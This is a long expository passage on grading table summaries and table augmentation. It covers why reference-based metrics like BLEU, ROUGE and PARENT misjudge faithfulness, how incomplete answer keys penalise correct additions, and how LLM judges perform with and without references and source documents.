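Faithfulness and salience are different, so it makes sense to grade them separately. A single overall mark would have hidden the mixed results in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which compared human summaries with those of five recent models. Human summaries scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points, while those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25.

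### How the older table tasks were graded

Xing and colleagues cite five works on table summarisation, each of which dealt with the writer's freedom differently. The oldest, *TSum* (Chen, Faloutsos and Papadimitriou, 2013), produces a ranked list of patterns instead of prose. For a table of patient records, the list contains patterns such as (male, adult, *), where the asterisk stands for any value. The method selects patterns using compression principles, so a good pattern is roughly one that describes many rows briefly.

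This makes "best" precise enough for a program to calculate, but only by choosing one definition of it. Describing three patients who reacted badly to a drug would hardly help compress a table of thousands, yet a doctor might care about those three more than anything else in it.

*Generating Titles for Web Tables* (Hancock, Lee and Yu, 2018) deals with very short summaries. For each of 10,102 tables, three crowd workers each wrote a title. If at least two of the titles were identical, that title became the ground truth, and otherwise the longest one did. In a sample of 50 tables, this rule picked the title that Hancock and colleagues thought best only 67% of the time.

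Zhang and colleagues collected conversational summaries of tables and had seven judges vote for the best summary of each table. They didn't let the judges see the table, because they wanted to put them in the position of someone listening to a voice assistant. That is a sensible way to find out what listeners like, but a summary with false numbers, stated confidently, could have won and become the ground truth. The judges did tend to prefer longer summaries with more numbers in them.

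| Work | Output | Who or what selects the facts | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Ranked patterns | A compression method | Compression criterion |
| Bao and colleagues | One sentence about a row | The writer | Word overlap with one reference |
| Hancock and colleagues | A title | The writer | Word overlap with one reference, and human ratings of relevance and readability |
| Zhang and colleagues | A summary of 30 to 50 words | The writer | Word overlap with the summary that won the vote |
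| Parikh and colleagues | One sentence about highlighted cells | An annotator, in advance | Overlap with up to three references and with the table, and human ratings of fluency, faithfulness and coverage |

Four of the five works relied on references, although none of those references was the only correct output.

### Whether a tighter task removes the problem

Parikh and colleagues tried to narrow the range of correct summaries by setting a tighter task in ToTTo. The model receives a Wikipedia table in which an annotator has highlighted some cells, and has to describe those cells in one sentence. The median table has 87 cells, of which three are highlighted.

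The dataset began with sentences already on Wikipedia that seemed to match a table. An annotator highlighted the cells that supported each sentence, deleted anything the table didn't support and replaced unclear pronouns with names. Other annotators then corrected the grammar. One sentence began with the sprinter Gabriele Becker winning a German under-23 title. The table didn't include that title, so the annotator cut it and kept her two events at the 1995 World Championships.

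If we highlight the "Total" row of the sales table, S2 is no longer suitable because it is about South. But a model can still write that sales rose by 60, rose by 12%, or rose from 500 to 560. Highlighting determines most of the selection but leaves the aggregation and wording open.

ToTTo's own reference sentences also vary. Three annotators worked separately on each example in its development and test sets, and all their final sentences serve as references. The annotators started from the same Wikipedia sentence, but the average overlap between their versions was 69, where 100 means identical. When raters compared one reference with the others, they found one more informative than the other in 38% of cases.

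The highlighting is also inconsistent, since all three annotators chose exactly the same cells only 74% of the time. Parikh and colleagues gave the model one annotator's cells, chosen at random, but kept the sentences of all three. A reference can therefore mention something that wasn't highlighted, and a model that follows the highlighting may lose marks for leaving it out. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) largely concerns repairing faulty inputs in ToTTo, and cites earlier work that found the target cells aren't always highlighted.

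The main drawback of highlighting cells is that ToTTo does not test whether a model can choose which facts to report. There are about 106,000 ways to pick three cells out of 87, but an annotator has already made that choice. The annotator picked cells because they supported a sentence someone had already written, not because they mattered to a reader. In the main experiments, the models received only the highlighted cells, their headings and some context such as the page title, so they could not choose other facts. A high score on ToTTo is therefore good evidence that a model can describe a few cells accurately, but almost no evidence that it can summarise a table.

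If we narrow the summary task until it has only one correct answer, we get a question like "Which region grew fastest?" That is table question answering, which MMTU already includes.

A less restrictive option is to tell the model what the reader wants to know and let it find the relevant facts. Kryściński and colleagues tested this on people by giving them three questions that their summary had to answer. The number of sentences that at least three of the five people marked rose from 0.63 to 1.39 per article, which is less than a third of the 4.5 that at least one person marked.

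*QTSUMM* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a task in which a model summarizes a table in response to a user's question. *FACTS* (2025) presents a system for this task. Human evaluators compared its summaries with others on three separate criteria, and preferred the *FACTS* summaries in 55% of cases for fully answering the question, 59% for factual accuracy and 60% for adding nothing unsupported. The first criterion is a form of salience, which evaluators can judge against a specific question.

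If the question about the sales table is how South did compared with the other regions, S2 is clearly better than S1, which doesn't mention South. But a summary reporting that South's share of sales fell from 40% to 34% would be at least as good as S2, so even with a specific question, the table has more than one correct summary.

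## Table augmentation and correct additions missing from the answer key

Some additions to a table have one right answer, while others have many. A company's missing stock ticker has only one correct value, but a list of French cities could continue in dozens of ways. The two works on table augmentation that Xing and colleagues cite cover both cases.

### Filling in values

Yakout, Ganjam and colleagues, in *InfoGather*, describe three operations on a list of things such as companies or products:

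- **Augmentation by attribute name:** the user supplies a heading, such as "headquarters", and the system fills in the column.
- **Augmentation by example:** the user fills in a few values and the system works out the rest.
- **Attribute discovery:** the system suggests headings.

The system draws on 573 million tables from web pages. It combines what it finds in tables that match the user's list directly and in those that match only through an intermediate table. Yakout and colleagues judge it by precision (the share of its values that are right) and coverage (the share of the list it can fill in).

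MMTU includes a task, which Xing and colleagues call semantic transformation, that is very close to augmentation by example. A model sees a few pairs, such as countries with their capitals, and has to supply the remaining capitals. GPT-5 scores 0.711 on this task and 0.742 on predicting missing cells. MMTU's tasks therefore show that Premise 3 is false for a good deal of augmentation.

Zhang and Chakrabarti, in *InfoGather+*, found that existing techniques worked well for text and facts that stay fixed, but poorly for numbers and facts that change over time. A company's revenue might appear as 5.2 in one table (billions of dollars, 2011) and as 4,800 in another (millions of dollars, 2010), and both can be correct. To fix this, they labelled columns with a unit, a scale and a date. A benchmark builder can specify these in the instruction, since a heading like "Revenue in 2011, US$ millions"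 has one right value for each company, apart from rounding.

### Hiding part of a finished table

Adding rows and columns is more open-ended. To test their spreadsheet assistant, Zhang and Balog took finished Wikipedia tables and hid part of each one. For row population, the system received the caption, all the headings and the names in the first one to five rows, and had to suggest more names. The names in the hidden rows were the ground truth. For column population, it received all the names and the first one to three headings, and the remaining headings were the ground truth.

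They tested each task on 1,000 tables, chosen from about 53,000 that had at least six rows, at least four columns and a left column containing only unique, identifiable names. These strict conditions let them grade "without any human intervention", so augmentation can be graded without an LLM judge.

The ground truth for each Wikipedia table is its hidden part, the one continuation the page's editors chose. Other continuations could have been just as good, so a correct suggestion needn't be equivalent to anything in the hidden part.

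Zhang and Balog's main metric was average precision, which rewards a system for putting correct answers near the top of a ranked list. If R is the number of answers in the key and P(k) is the share of the first k suggestions that are in the key, then

average precision = (1/R) × the sum of P(k) over every position k that holds an answer from the key

Suppose a table lists Paris and Lyon, the hidden rows are Marseille and Nice, and a system makes four suggestions.

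| Position | Suggestion | In the hidden rows? | P(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toulouse | No | 0 |
| 2 | Marseille | Yes | 1/2 |
| 3 | Lille | No | 1/3 |
| 4 | Nice | Yes | 2/4 |

The average precision is (1/2 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.5, although all four suggestions are French cities.

Suppose the table is meant for cities with more than 300,000 inhabitants. Toulouse belongs in it, with about 500,000, but Lille doesn't, with fewer than 250,000. If we add Toulouse to the key, the same list scores (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.92. But a complete key would also include Nantes and Montpellier, which the system failed to suggest, and that lowers the score to 0.55. Using the incomplete key penalised a correct suggestion and hid two omissions, and these errors nearly cancelled out only by luck.

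A caption such as "French cities with over 300,000 inhabitants" would define which rows belong in the table, and a census would provide the complete answer key. Column headings are harder to specify, because a caption rarely determines what else a reader would like to know about each city.

### What hidden rows reward

The best version of Zhang and Balog's system had a mean average precision of 0.59 to 0.63 for rows, depending on how many rows it was given, and 0.57 to 0.59 for columns. Scores varied widely between tables. For rows, 285 of the 1,000 tables got a perfect score and 42 got zero. For columns, 427 got a perfect score and 186 got zero.

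Most of the difference seems to come from how common a table's contents are. Where the row suggestions scored perfectly, an average of 127 other tables contained at least one of the hidden names, compared with 18 where they scored zero. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can continue a table conventionally. A zero is harder to interpret, because the suggestions may have been bad, or good but different from what the editors wrote.

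A system could also lose marks for wording a correct heading differently from the answer key. Zhang and Balog standardised small variations, so that "Dates" or "date:" would match "Date", but this wouldn't match synonyms such as "Inhabitants" and "Population".

*TableGPT2* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the same metric to test LLMs on row population, with about 300 tables. GPT-4o scored 53.4 out of 100, and the smaller of the paper's two table-trained models scored 60.0. The ten other models all scored 15 or below, including one from the Qwen2.5 family, on which the paper's own models were built. It's hard to say how much of that gap comes from knowledge and how much from familiarity with the kind of list the test expects. LLMs also train on Wikipedia, so a model may have memorized the hidden rows of a Wikipedia table.

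### How many correct answers are missing

*Something's Fishy In The Data Lake* (Boutaleb, Amann and colleagues, 2025) looked for missing answers in table union search benchmarks. In this task, a system receives a table and searches a large collection for other tables whose rows could be added to it. Two tables are "unionable" if they hold the same kind of information, even under different headings.

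One way to get an answer key is to cut a table into pieces and label the pieces as unionable with each other. This takes little effort, but the pieces look so alike that the task becomes too easy. On three benchmarks of this kind, methods that only compare words performed about as well as the specialised systems, with a precision of at least 0.98.

LakeBench, a much larger benchmark built from government data and web tables, relies on human labels. People can label only the pairs they see, so a suitable table that the initial search misses never enters the answer key.

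The low scores on LakeBench made Boutaleb and colleagues suspicious. On the web tables, the best method had a precision of 0.26 over its first 20 results, out of a possible 0.81. This method uses SBERT, a general-purpose language model, to measure how similar two tables are. They counted how many of its top results were missing from the answer key. The key counts every table as a match for itself, so the first result is always correct. The last column leaves out this self-match.

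| Results counted per table | Missing from the key | Missing, leaving out the table itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.0% | 22% |
| 3 | 19.8% | 30% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 39% |
| 5 | 37.7% | 47% |

A result missing from the key could still be wrong, so the researchers checked a random sample of 20 of the highest-ranked disagreements and judged 19 correct. The sample was small and the checkers already suspected a problem, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is still about 75%. If that rate held for the web tables, about one in six of SBERT's best suggestions (0.75 × 22%) would have been correct but marked wrong.

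Some of the missing pairs are hard to dispute, such as two tables of baseball statistics with identical columns. Whether others are correct depends on the purpose. In one pair, both tables give Canadian employment figures, one by hourly wage and the other by weekly wage. Boutaleb and colleagues call these "potentially unionable". An analyst studying wages might well want both, but adding up the combined rows could count many employees twice.

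The true number of omissions may be higher. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers removed more than 2.7 million web tables that were not in the answer key. Some of these were probably correct additions too, but SBERT could not have found them because they had been removed.

These omissions are unlikely to be random. A system that searches in roughly the same way as the benchmark's builders will tend to find the tables they labelled, while one that searches differently will lose marks for finding other tables. Boutaleb and colleagues didn't measure how much this changes the rankings.

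### Asking an LLM to settle the disputes

Boutaleb and colleagues also examined UGEN, a benchmark whose tables came from an LLM. They used a different LLM, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, to judge table pairs on which a search method and the answer key disagreed. They gave the model both tables in full but left out their names, which might have revealed the topic. The prompt explained when two tables are unionable and included examples the researchers had picked from UGEN. The model judged each pair five times.

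In the first version of UGEN, the judge rejected the key's label for about 59% of the pairs. (Two rows in the published breakdown have the same label. One is a misprint, but the total is about 59% either way.) The researchers gave the judge disputed pairs, so this isn't an error rate for the whole key. Some of the rejected labels were plainly wrong. For example, the key said that two archaeology tables couldn't be combined, although they had the same columns in a different order.

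It is unclear how far to trust the judge on the less obvious pairs. The researchers checked 20 of its outputs and reported strong agreement with human judgement, but gave no figure. The judge also followed their account of what makes tables unionable. They note that the field has no precise definition, so some of the disagreement may be about what "unionable" means.

### When the model chooses the columns

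Union search selects from a fixed collection of tables. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2025) studied a more open task with arXiv2Table, a benchmark of 1,957 literature-review tables in which each row describes a research paper. Given a request and a pool of papers, the model must select the relevant papers, decide on the columns and fill in the cells.

Original captions such as "Performance comparison of different approaches" were too vague to work well as requests. GPT-4o rewrote them to state each table's purpose without revealing its columns. One rewritten request was for a comparison of methods for editing a model's knowledge, focusing on their performance on question-answering datasets.

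For the rows, Wang and colleagues largely avoided the Toulouse problem. They added similar papers from outside each table to the pool, but had trained annotators check that these papers didn't belong. Two annotators judged each paper and agreed 94% of the time in the first round. People have therefore considered and rejected any paper outside the key, but they could see the original table, which may have nudged them towards its authors' choices.

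The columns had no such check. Wang and colleagues instead compare the generated table with the original by asking questions:

1. GPT-4o writes yes/no questions from the original table. They cover every column, every cell and ten randomly chosen pairs of cells.
2. GPT-4o answers these questions using only the generated table, and answers "no" if it can't find the information. The share of "yes" answers is the recall.
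3. An LLM then writes questions from the generated table and answers them using the original. The share of "yes" answers is the precision.

This allows for differences in wording, because a column headed "Evaluation data" can answer a question about datasets, but it penalizes useful columns that the original table lacks. Suppose the original columns are method, dataset and accuracy, and a model produces these plus training cost and code availability. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 3/5, so its F1 (which combines the two) is 0.75. The score would be the same if the two extra columns were useless. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that new content beyond the original table "is not credited".

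Extra columns need some penalty, because otherwise a model could win by adding as many columns as possible. A simple method that makes a separate table for each paper and then merges them had a column recall of 68.0% with GPT-4o, but a precision of only 34.2%. The researchers' own method had a recall of 59.4% and a precision of 51.5%. Nearly half of its column content had no support in the original tables, and the score doesn't measure how much of that content would have been useful to a reader.

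To check the grading, people answered 300 of the questions for each of four methods, and their answers matched GPT-4o's between 97.3% and 98.6% of the time. This is strong evidence that GPT-4o can detect whether a table contains a given piece of information. But because people answered the same questions as GPT-4o, the check doesn't test whether the original table contains everything worth including.

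### Checking a value that nobody has stored

The judges in both studies had two tables to compare. If a model adds a value that is in neither the original table nor the answer key, the judge needs something else to check it against.

| Added value | What a grader can check it against |
|---|---|
| Each region's share of total sales | The table |
| The accuracy reported in a research paper | The paper |
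| The name of a regional manager | The company's records |
| A sales forecast for next year | Only the method, until the year is over |

Tables for literature reviews can be checked against the papers they summarize. After filling in a table, Wang and colleagues' system does this and blanks out any value that the text doesn't support. A grader could use the same check to give credit for accurate extra columns, but it would still have to decide whether anyone needs them.

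Without a document to check against, an LLM judge has to rely on what it learned in training, and it may have learned the same falsehoods as the model it is grading. When Xing and colleagues had o4-mini classify its own wrong answers on MMTU, it attributed 10.6% of them to incorrect knowledge and another 3.3% to invented facts. Suppose a model adds 100 values, 20 of them wrong, and the judge shares 10 of those mistakes. If the judge gets everything else right, it will report an accuracy of 90% instead of 80%, and running it again won't correct the error. The judge could also reject a correct value because the fact is obscure or recent.

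Neither Boutaleb and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested a judge on values like these, so their agreement figures are only weak evidence that a judge would work here. A safer approach is to require the model to give a source for every value it adds. The judge then checks whether the source supports the value, which is a test of faithfulness and much closer to what Wang and colleagues tested.

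Additions have a practical advantage over summaries because they are short and different models often suggest the same ones. Once someone has confirmed that Toulouse belongs in the table, the benchmark's builders can add it to the answer key and regrade every model's saved answers.

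## Grading against a reference answer

Adding each newly confirmed answer to the key works for city names, but two models rarely write the same summary. Researchers have therefore usually compared summaries with references instead. How well a reference works as an answer key depends on how the grader compares the output with it, and on whether a good output has to resemble it.

### Counting shared words

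The best-known measure is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. As Papineni (2002) describes it, BLEU is based on the share of a translation's words and phrases that also occur in professional reference translations. It averages this share over phrases of different lengths, usually one to four words. It also penalises short outputs, since a system could otherwise score well by writing only a few words that were likely to match.

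Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced a family of similar measures for summaries. The simplest, ROUGE-1, counts single words. A common version is

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the output + words in the reference)

Suppose S1 ("Sales rose 12% to 560, and East grew fastest, by 50%") is the reference for the sales table. The table below shows how three other summaries score against it. The last one states the same facts as S1 in different words.

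| Summary | True? | Words | Shared with S1 | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3: "Sales rose 12% to 560, and South grew fastest, by 50%." | No | 11 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| S2: "South stayed the largest region, although its sales fell 5%." | Yes | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| "Revenue climbed 12%, reaching 560, with the strongest growth in East (50%)." | Yes | 12 | 4 | 0.35 | 0 |

The false summary wins easily. S3 differs from the reference in only one word, and ROUGE-1 gives that word no more weight than "and". The two true summaries get a BLEU score of zero because neither shares even a two-word phrase with S1. (Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole set of outputs, where zeros are rare.)

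Choosing a different reference doesn't fix this. If S2 is the reference, S3 shares "South" and "sales" with it and scores 0.19, while the true S1 shares only "sales" and scores 0.10. A common approach is to use several references and keep the highest score. With both S1 and S2 as references, those two summaries would score 1, but S3 would still score 0.91. Adding references can raise the scores of true summaries, but it can never lower the score of a false one.

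These scores are perfectly objective, but they aren't a valid measure of whether a summary is true.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

Embedding scores are meant to give credit for rewording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a word in its context, and words with similar uses get similar numbers. BERTScore, a popular example, compares the embeddings of the words in the output with those in the reference, so "climbed" can count as close to "rose". But "South" and "East" also have similar uses, so an embedding score would probably give S3 too high a score as well.

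Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, tested both kinds of score on questions about tables. They had a language model write 175 answers from the right table row, and another 175 from a row where they had swapped the correct value for a different one from the same column. Human annotators confirmed that about 94% of the first group were right and 98% of the second group were wrong.

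Neither BERTScore nor SacreBLEU, a standardised version of BLEU, could separate the two groups. In one example, from another dataset, the question asks for a city's population and the reference answer is 1,375. A correct reply got a BERTScore of 0.83, and a reply of 45,000 got 0.81. In a second example, the wrong reply scored slightly higher than the right one on both measures.

The failure occurred because the models replied in full sentences, the stored answers were a few characters long, and neither measure can isolate the part of a sentence that answers the question. Having many good outputs was not the cause, since these questions have only one right answer. A grader that understood the question could avoid this problem, but it could still mark S2 down for not resembling S1.

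### Bringing the table back in

Another approach is to compare the output with the table as well as the reference. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) introduces a measure called PARENT that does this. The paper mainly uses WikiBio, a dataset that pairs tables of facts about people with short descriptions from Wikipedia. Crowd workers judged that 62% of these descriptions contained something the table didn't support.

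One table is about the drummer Michael Dahlquist. The reference mentions his band, Silkworm, but the table doesn't. Dhingra and colleagues scored three invented outputs, all of which began with his name and dates:

| Rest of the output | Does the table support it? | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" | No | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| "was a drummer" | Yes | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
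| "was a drummer from Seattle, Washington" | Yes | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU puts the false output first because it has the same sentence structure as the reference. PARENT puts it last. It works as follows:

1. **Precision:** A word or phrase in the output gets full credit if it occurs in the reference. If not, it gets partial credit according to how likely the table is to support it. In the simplest version, this likelihood is the share of the phrase's words that appear anywhere in the table.
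2. **Recall against the reference:** The output gets credit for covering what is in the reference, but phrases that the table doesn't support count for little. Leaving out "Silkworm" therefore costs almost nothing.
3. **Recall against the table:** The output also gets credit for each table entry it mentions.
4. **Combination:** A weighted average combines the two recalls, and an F-score combines the result with precision.

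Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 human choices between pairs of descriptions. Across 13 versions of the same model, PARENT's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with human preferences, compared with 0.41 for BLEU and −0.59 for ROUGE. Choosing among these versions by ROUGE would therefore have tended to favor the worse ones. On individual pairs, PARENT matched the human choice only about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% for guessing. Only one worker judged each pair, so some of the disagreement is probably human error.

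BLEU also did badly when the references were accurate. Among the 13 versions, its correlation with human preferences was worst on examples where the table supported everything in the reference. These references left out much of the table, and BLEU penalised models for including more of it. A correct reference can still be a poor standard because other outputs are correct too.

PARENT also works poorly on the sales table. With S1 as the reference, the simplest version gives S3 a precision of 0.84 and S2 a precision of 0.20, and S3 scores at least as high as S2 on both kinds of recall. The one wrong word in S3, "South", gets full credit because it appears in the table, and PARENT can't detect that it is in the wrong place. This matters a lot in a table that compares regions, but less in WikiBio, where each table is about one person and a matching word is usually about that person too.

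### When resemblance and faithfulness diverge

Two studies from October 2026 compared reference scores with checks against the source. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, 2026) used 500 examples from ToTTo, a dataset where models describe highlighted table cells in one sentence. Its main model was LLaDA, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. A separate language model estimated how strongly the table supported each sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1.

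With no example descriptions in its prompt, LLaDA scored 11.3 on BLEU and 0.78 on support. With five examples, BLEU rose to 22.0 and support fell to 0.52. After further training on ToTTo, and with one example in the prompt, BLEU reached 24.2, the highest in the study, but support was only 0.36. The examples and training apparently taught the model to imitate the references' style without making it more factually accurate.

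Part of the drop may have a less worrying explanation. A model without examples may stick closely to the table's wording, which makes its sentences easy for an automatic checker to confirm. Merimi and colleagues checked 30 outputs per model by hand, using three examples in the prompt, and found 47% of them faithful before the extra training and 27% after it. This result points the same way, but 30 outputs are too few to settle the matter. All the models were fairly small, so larger ones may behave differently.

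In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) studied a related task in which a model turns a list of facts (such as a person, the relation "club" and a team) into sentences. They compared eight reference-based measures, including BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and PARENT, with LLM judges that saw the facts but no reference. The reference-based measures correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.92, but with the judges' faithfulness scores at only 0.06 to 0.36.

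Those last figures make the disagreement look larger than it is. One judge found a faithfulness error in only 4.5% of the outputs of Google's Gemma-4-31B, so nearly all of them tied for the top score. With so many ties, even a perfect measure couldn't have had a rank correlation above about 0.36. For T5-large, an older model trained specifically for the task, the judge found errors in 17.5% of outputs, and the highest possible correlation was about 0.66.

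The model rankings are better evidence. On one dataset, T5-large had the highest BLEU score of the six models, at 58.6 against 53.7 for Gemma, but the judges ranked it second from last for faithfulness.

The judges may not have been right, however. Human checks of 110 outputs each from T5-large and another recent model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, found faithfulness problems in 14 of T5-large's outputs and 9 of Nemotron's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judges were good at spotting contradictions and garbled names, which only T5-large produced in this sample. But they flagged only one of the 12 outputs that added plausible details the facts didn't support, and most of those 12 came from Nemotron. So reference scores miss a good deal of unfaithfulness, and judges that see the source also miss some.

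### Showing the reference to a judge

An LLM judge can use a reference answer more intelligently than a count of matching words can. Wolff and Hulsebos gave a judge the question, the model's reply and the stored answer, and asked whether the reply matched the stored value. The judge, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, accepted 95.8% of the correct answers and rejected 98% of the wrong ones, though a table in the same paper gives 99.2% for the wrong ones. BERTScore and SacreBLEU couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones on the same kinds of replies.

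This is impressive, but the task is fairly easy. The judge has to find the city's population in a sentence and compare it with 1,375, without having to work out the population itself.

Horn and Keuper (2026), in *Beyond String Matching*, tested LLM judges on a harder comparison, where the right answer is a whole table that can appear in several formats. Three people rated 518 tables that programs had extracted from PDF files, scoring each from 0 to 10 for how well it preserved the original's content. The best rule-based measure had a correlation of 0.70 with the average human rating. The eight LLM judges, which saw both tables, had correlations of 0.76 to 0.94.

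The rule-based measures mostly compare structure and strings of characters. They penalise harmless changes, such as writing "N/A" for a dash, but barely lower the score when a program turns 1.12 into 112 or −2.8 into 2.8, because each error involves a single character. The judges' advantage didn't depend on clever prompting. Seven of the eight judges beat every rule-based measure with all three prompt versions, one of which was a single sentence, and the eighth did so with two.

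The LLM judges' agreement with the human raters may be overstated. To help the raters find small errors in large tables, Horn and Keuper showed them possible differences identified by Claude Opus 4.6, which was also the judge with the correlation of 0.94. The open model Gemma-4-31b-it, which had no part in producing these hints, reached 0.93. The hints could still have drawn the raters' attention to the kinds of errors that LLMs notice, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

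The extracted tables vary in form, but every correct one has the same content as the original, so there is still a single ground truth. The LLM judge identifies equivalent tables that a script would miss.

LLM judges don't always grade by the reference they are given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced right answers with unrelated wrong ones and asked judges to grade by the answer supplied. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance. It often rejected replies that matched the supplied answer, presumably because it recognized the answer as false. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so this may be less of a problem with newer judges. It could still matter for tables with revised or fictional figures, where the benchmark's right answer differs from what the judge learned in training.

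### What happens with summaries

In all of these tests, the reference was the only acceptable answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested what happens when the reference is one of many acceptable answers. They kept the judge and its basic instructions the same and changed only what it saw. They call a judge "blind" if it sees the output without its source, and "informed" if it sees both.

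Kumar and colleagues' main experiment on references used 632 sentences from machine-written summaries of news articles. Human annotators had marked about half of the sentences as containing errors, and the judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to find them. Kumar and colleagues measured the judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty sentences it flags and the share of correct sentences it leaves alone. A judge that flags everything, or flags at random, gets 0.5. They also measured precision, the share of flagged sentences that were faulty.

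| What the judge saw besides the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| A reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| The article and a reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

The blind judge did little better than chance because it flagged nearly every sentence as wrong. Giving it the article helped mainly because it then accepted most of the correct sentences. A human-written reference summary alone did not help.

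Surprisingly, the last row shows that adding a correct summary of the article made the judge much worse, even though it already had the article, which was all it needed. The article had raised precision from 0.544 to 0.739, and adding the reference reversed 82% of that gain (0.160 of 0.195) and 74% of the gain in balanced accuracy. Kumar and colleagues did two more runs of each test that used the reference and got almost the same results.

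Kumar and colleagues think the judge flags a faithful sentence when the reference doesn't mention the same fact. With S1 as the reference, for example, the judge might mark S2's claim about South as unsupported. They suggest that the judge relies on the reference instead of checking the article because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching a long one. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

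A better judge doesn't seem to make up for a missing source document. On 1,100 claims from another collection, three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it was less accurate without the document than the cheapest was with it.

### The same test with one right answer

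Kumar and colleagues also ran the test on 500 pairs of right and wrong answers to factual questions. With only the question and the answer, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645. It rose to 0.852 with a passage containing the relevant facts, and to 0.919 with the reference answer instead of the passage. Adding the reference to the passage raised accuracy by 0.051, although the same addition had been very harmful for news summaries.

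Some of the reference's advantage here is almost automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to approve. Kumar and colleagues point out that the share of wrong answers caught is a fairer comparison. By that measure, the reference clearly did no harm, but it was only slightly ahead of the passage, at 88% against 85%.

In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) found a similar contrast with 14 "decision models", which give probabilities for possible verdicts without writing text. The models graded responses first with a checklist of questions, then by whether the final answer agreed with a reference that GPT-5.6 had written. On JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognise correct answers, all 14 did better with the reference, by 9 to 20 percentage points. On RewardBench 2, which also includes open-ended requests, 11 of the 14 did worse with the reference,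 although most losses were under four points.

### How far to trust the result

Kumar and both co-authors work at a company, Hosho. They wrote down 83 predictions in advance and tested 81. Only 32 met the numerical bar they had set, though 50 went in the predicted direction. Both main predictions about reference summaries held. The predictions have no independent timestamp, so outsiders can't confirm when they were made.

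The false alarm rates are probably too high in absolute terms. The judge read each summary three times, and a complaint in any one reading counted. Another language model then matched each complaint to a sentence, and nobody checked the matches by hand. Both problems affect every row of the table, so they are unlikely to have created the large gap between judging with the article alone and judging with the article and a reference.

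These experiments used news articles and written passages, not tables, which is a bigger limitation here. Finding South's sales in a five-row table is much easier than finding a fact in a long article, so a judge might rely on the reference less. If the table had thousands of rows, the judge might rely on the reference more. The finding also comes from one collection of summaries and one judge, which is no longer a recent model.

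There is also evidence that references help LLM judges. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models on choosing the better of two responses, mostly on open-ended tasks. The judges agreed with human choices 73.7% of the time without a reference and 79.1% with one written by GPT-4o. On summaries written to specific instructions, agreement rose from 71.0% to 74.5%. Most of the gain depended on explaining how to use the reference, since two older prompts that included a reference but gave little guidance reached only 74.0% and 74.8%.

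One possible explanation is that differing from the reference matters less when the judge chooses between two responses. If neither resembles the reference, the judge can't penalize only one of them for it. But Shi and colleagues also report gains when judges scored responses one at a time, so this can't be the full explanation.

The difference between the judges' tasks probably matters more. Shi and colleagues' judges had to choose the response that people would prefer, and a good example can show a weak judge what a strong response looks like. Kumar and colleagues' judge had to find errors, and it seems to have treated anything missing from the reference as an error. They don't report trying a prompt that tells the judge other summaries are acceptable too, which might well have reduced the damage.

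Even the better prompt would cause problems with the sales table, because it instructs the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, and nearly everything in S2 goes beyond S1.

### Why a reference needs to be unique

Suppose that 80% of a model's summaries are right and that each table has K equally good summaries, ignoring differences in wording. One of them is the reference. A right summary is equally likely to be any of the K, and a wrong one never matches the reference. If a summary doesn't match, the probability that it is nevertheless right is

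0.8 × (1 − 1/K) / (0.8 × (1 − 1/K) + 0.2)

| Number of good summaries (K) | Probability that a non-matching summary is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 171 | 79.9% |

If a task has only one good answer, an output that doesn't match it must be wrong. But the 19 simple statements about the sales table can be paired in 171 ways. If all of these pairs are good answers, a mismatch with the reference only lowers the probability that the output is good from 80% to 79.9%. A mismatch would be somewhat more informative in practice, because real writers favour facts like the total and the fastest-growing region rather than choosing at random. A more capable judge wouldn't change the result, because the calculation already assumes a grader that recognises every match.

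Even when a table has many good summaries, a match with the reference is good evidence for a summary and a contradiction is good evidence against it, provided that the reference is correct and the grader compares meanings instead of counting words. For example, a judge with S1 as its reference can reject S3, because East and South can't both have grown fastest. So a reference is useful for checking the facts it covers, which are all the facts that matter when a question has one answer.

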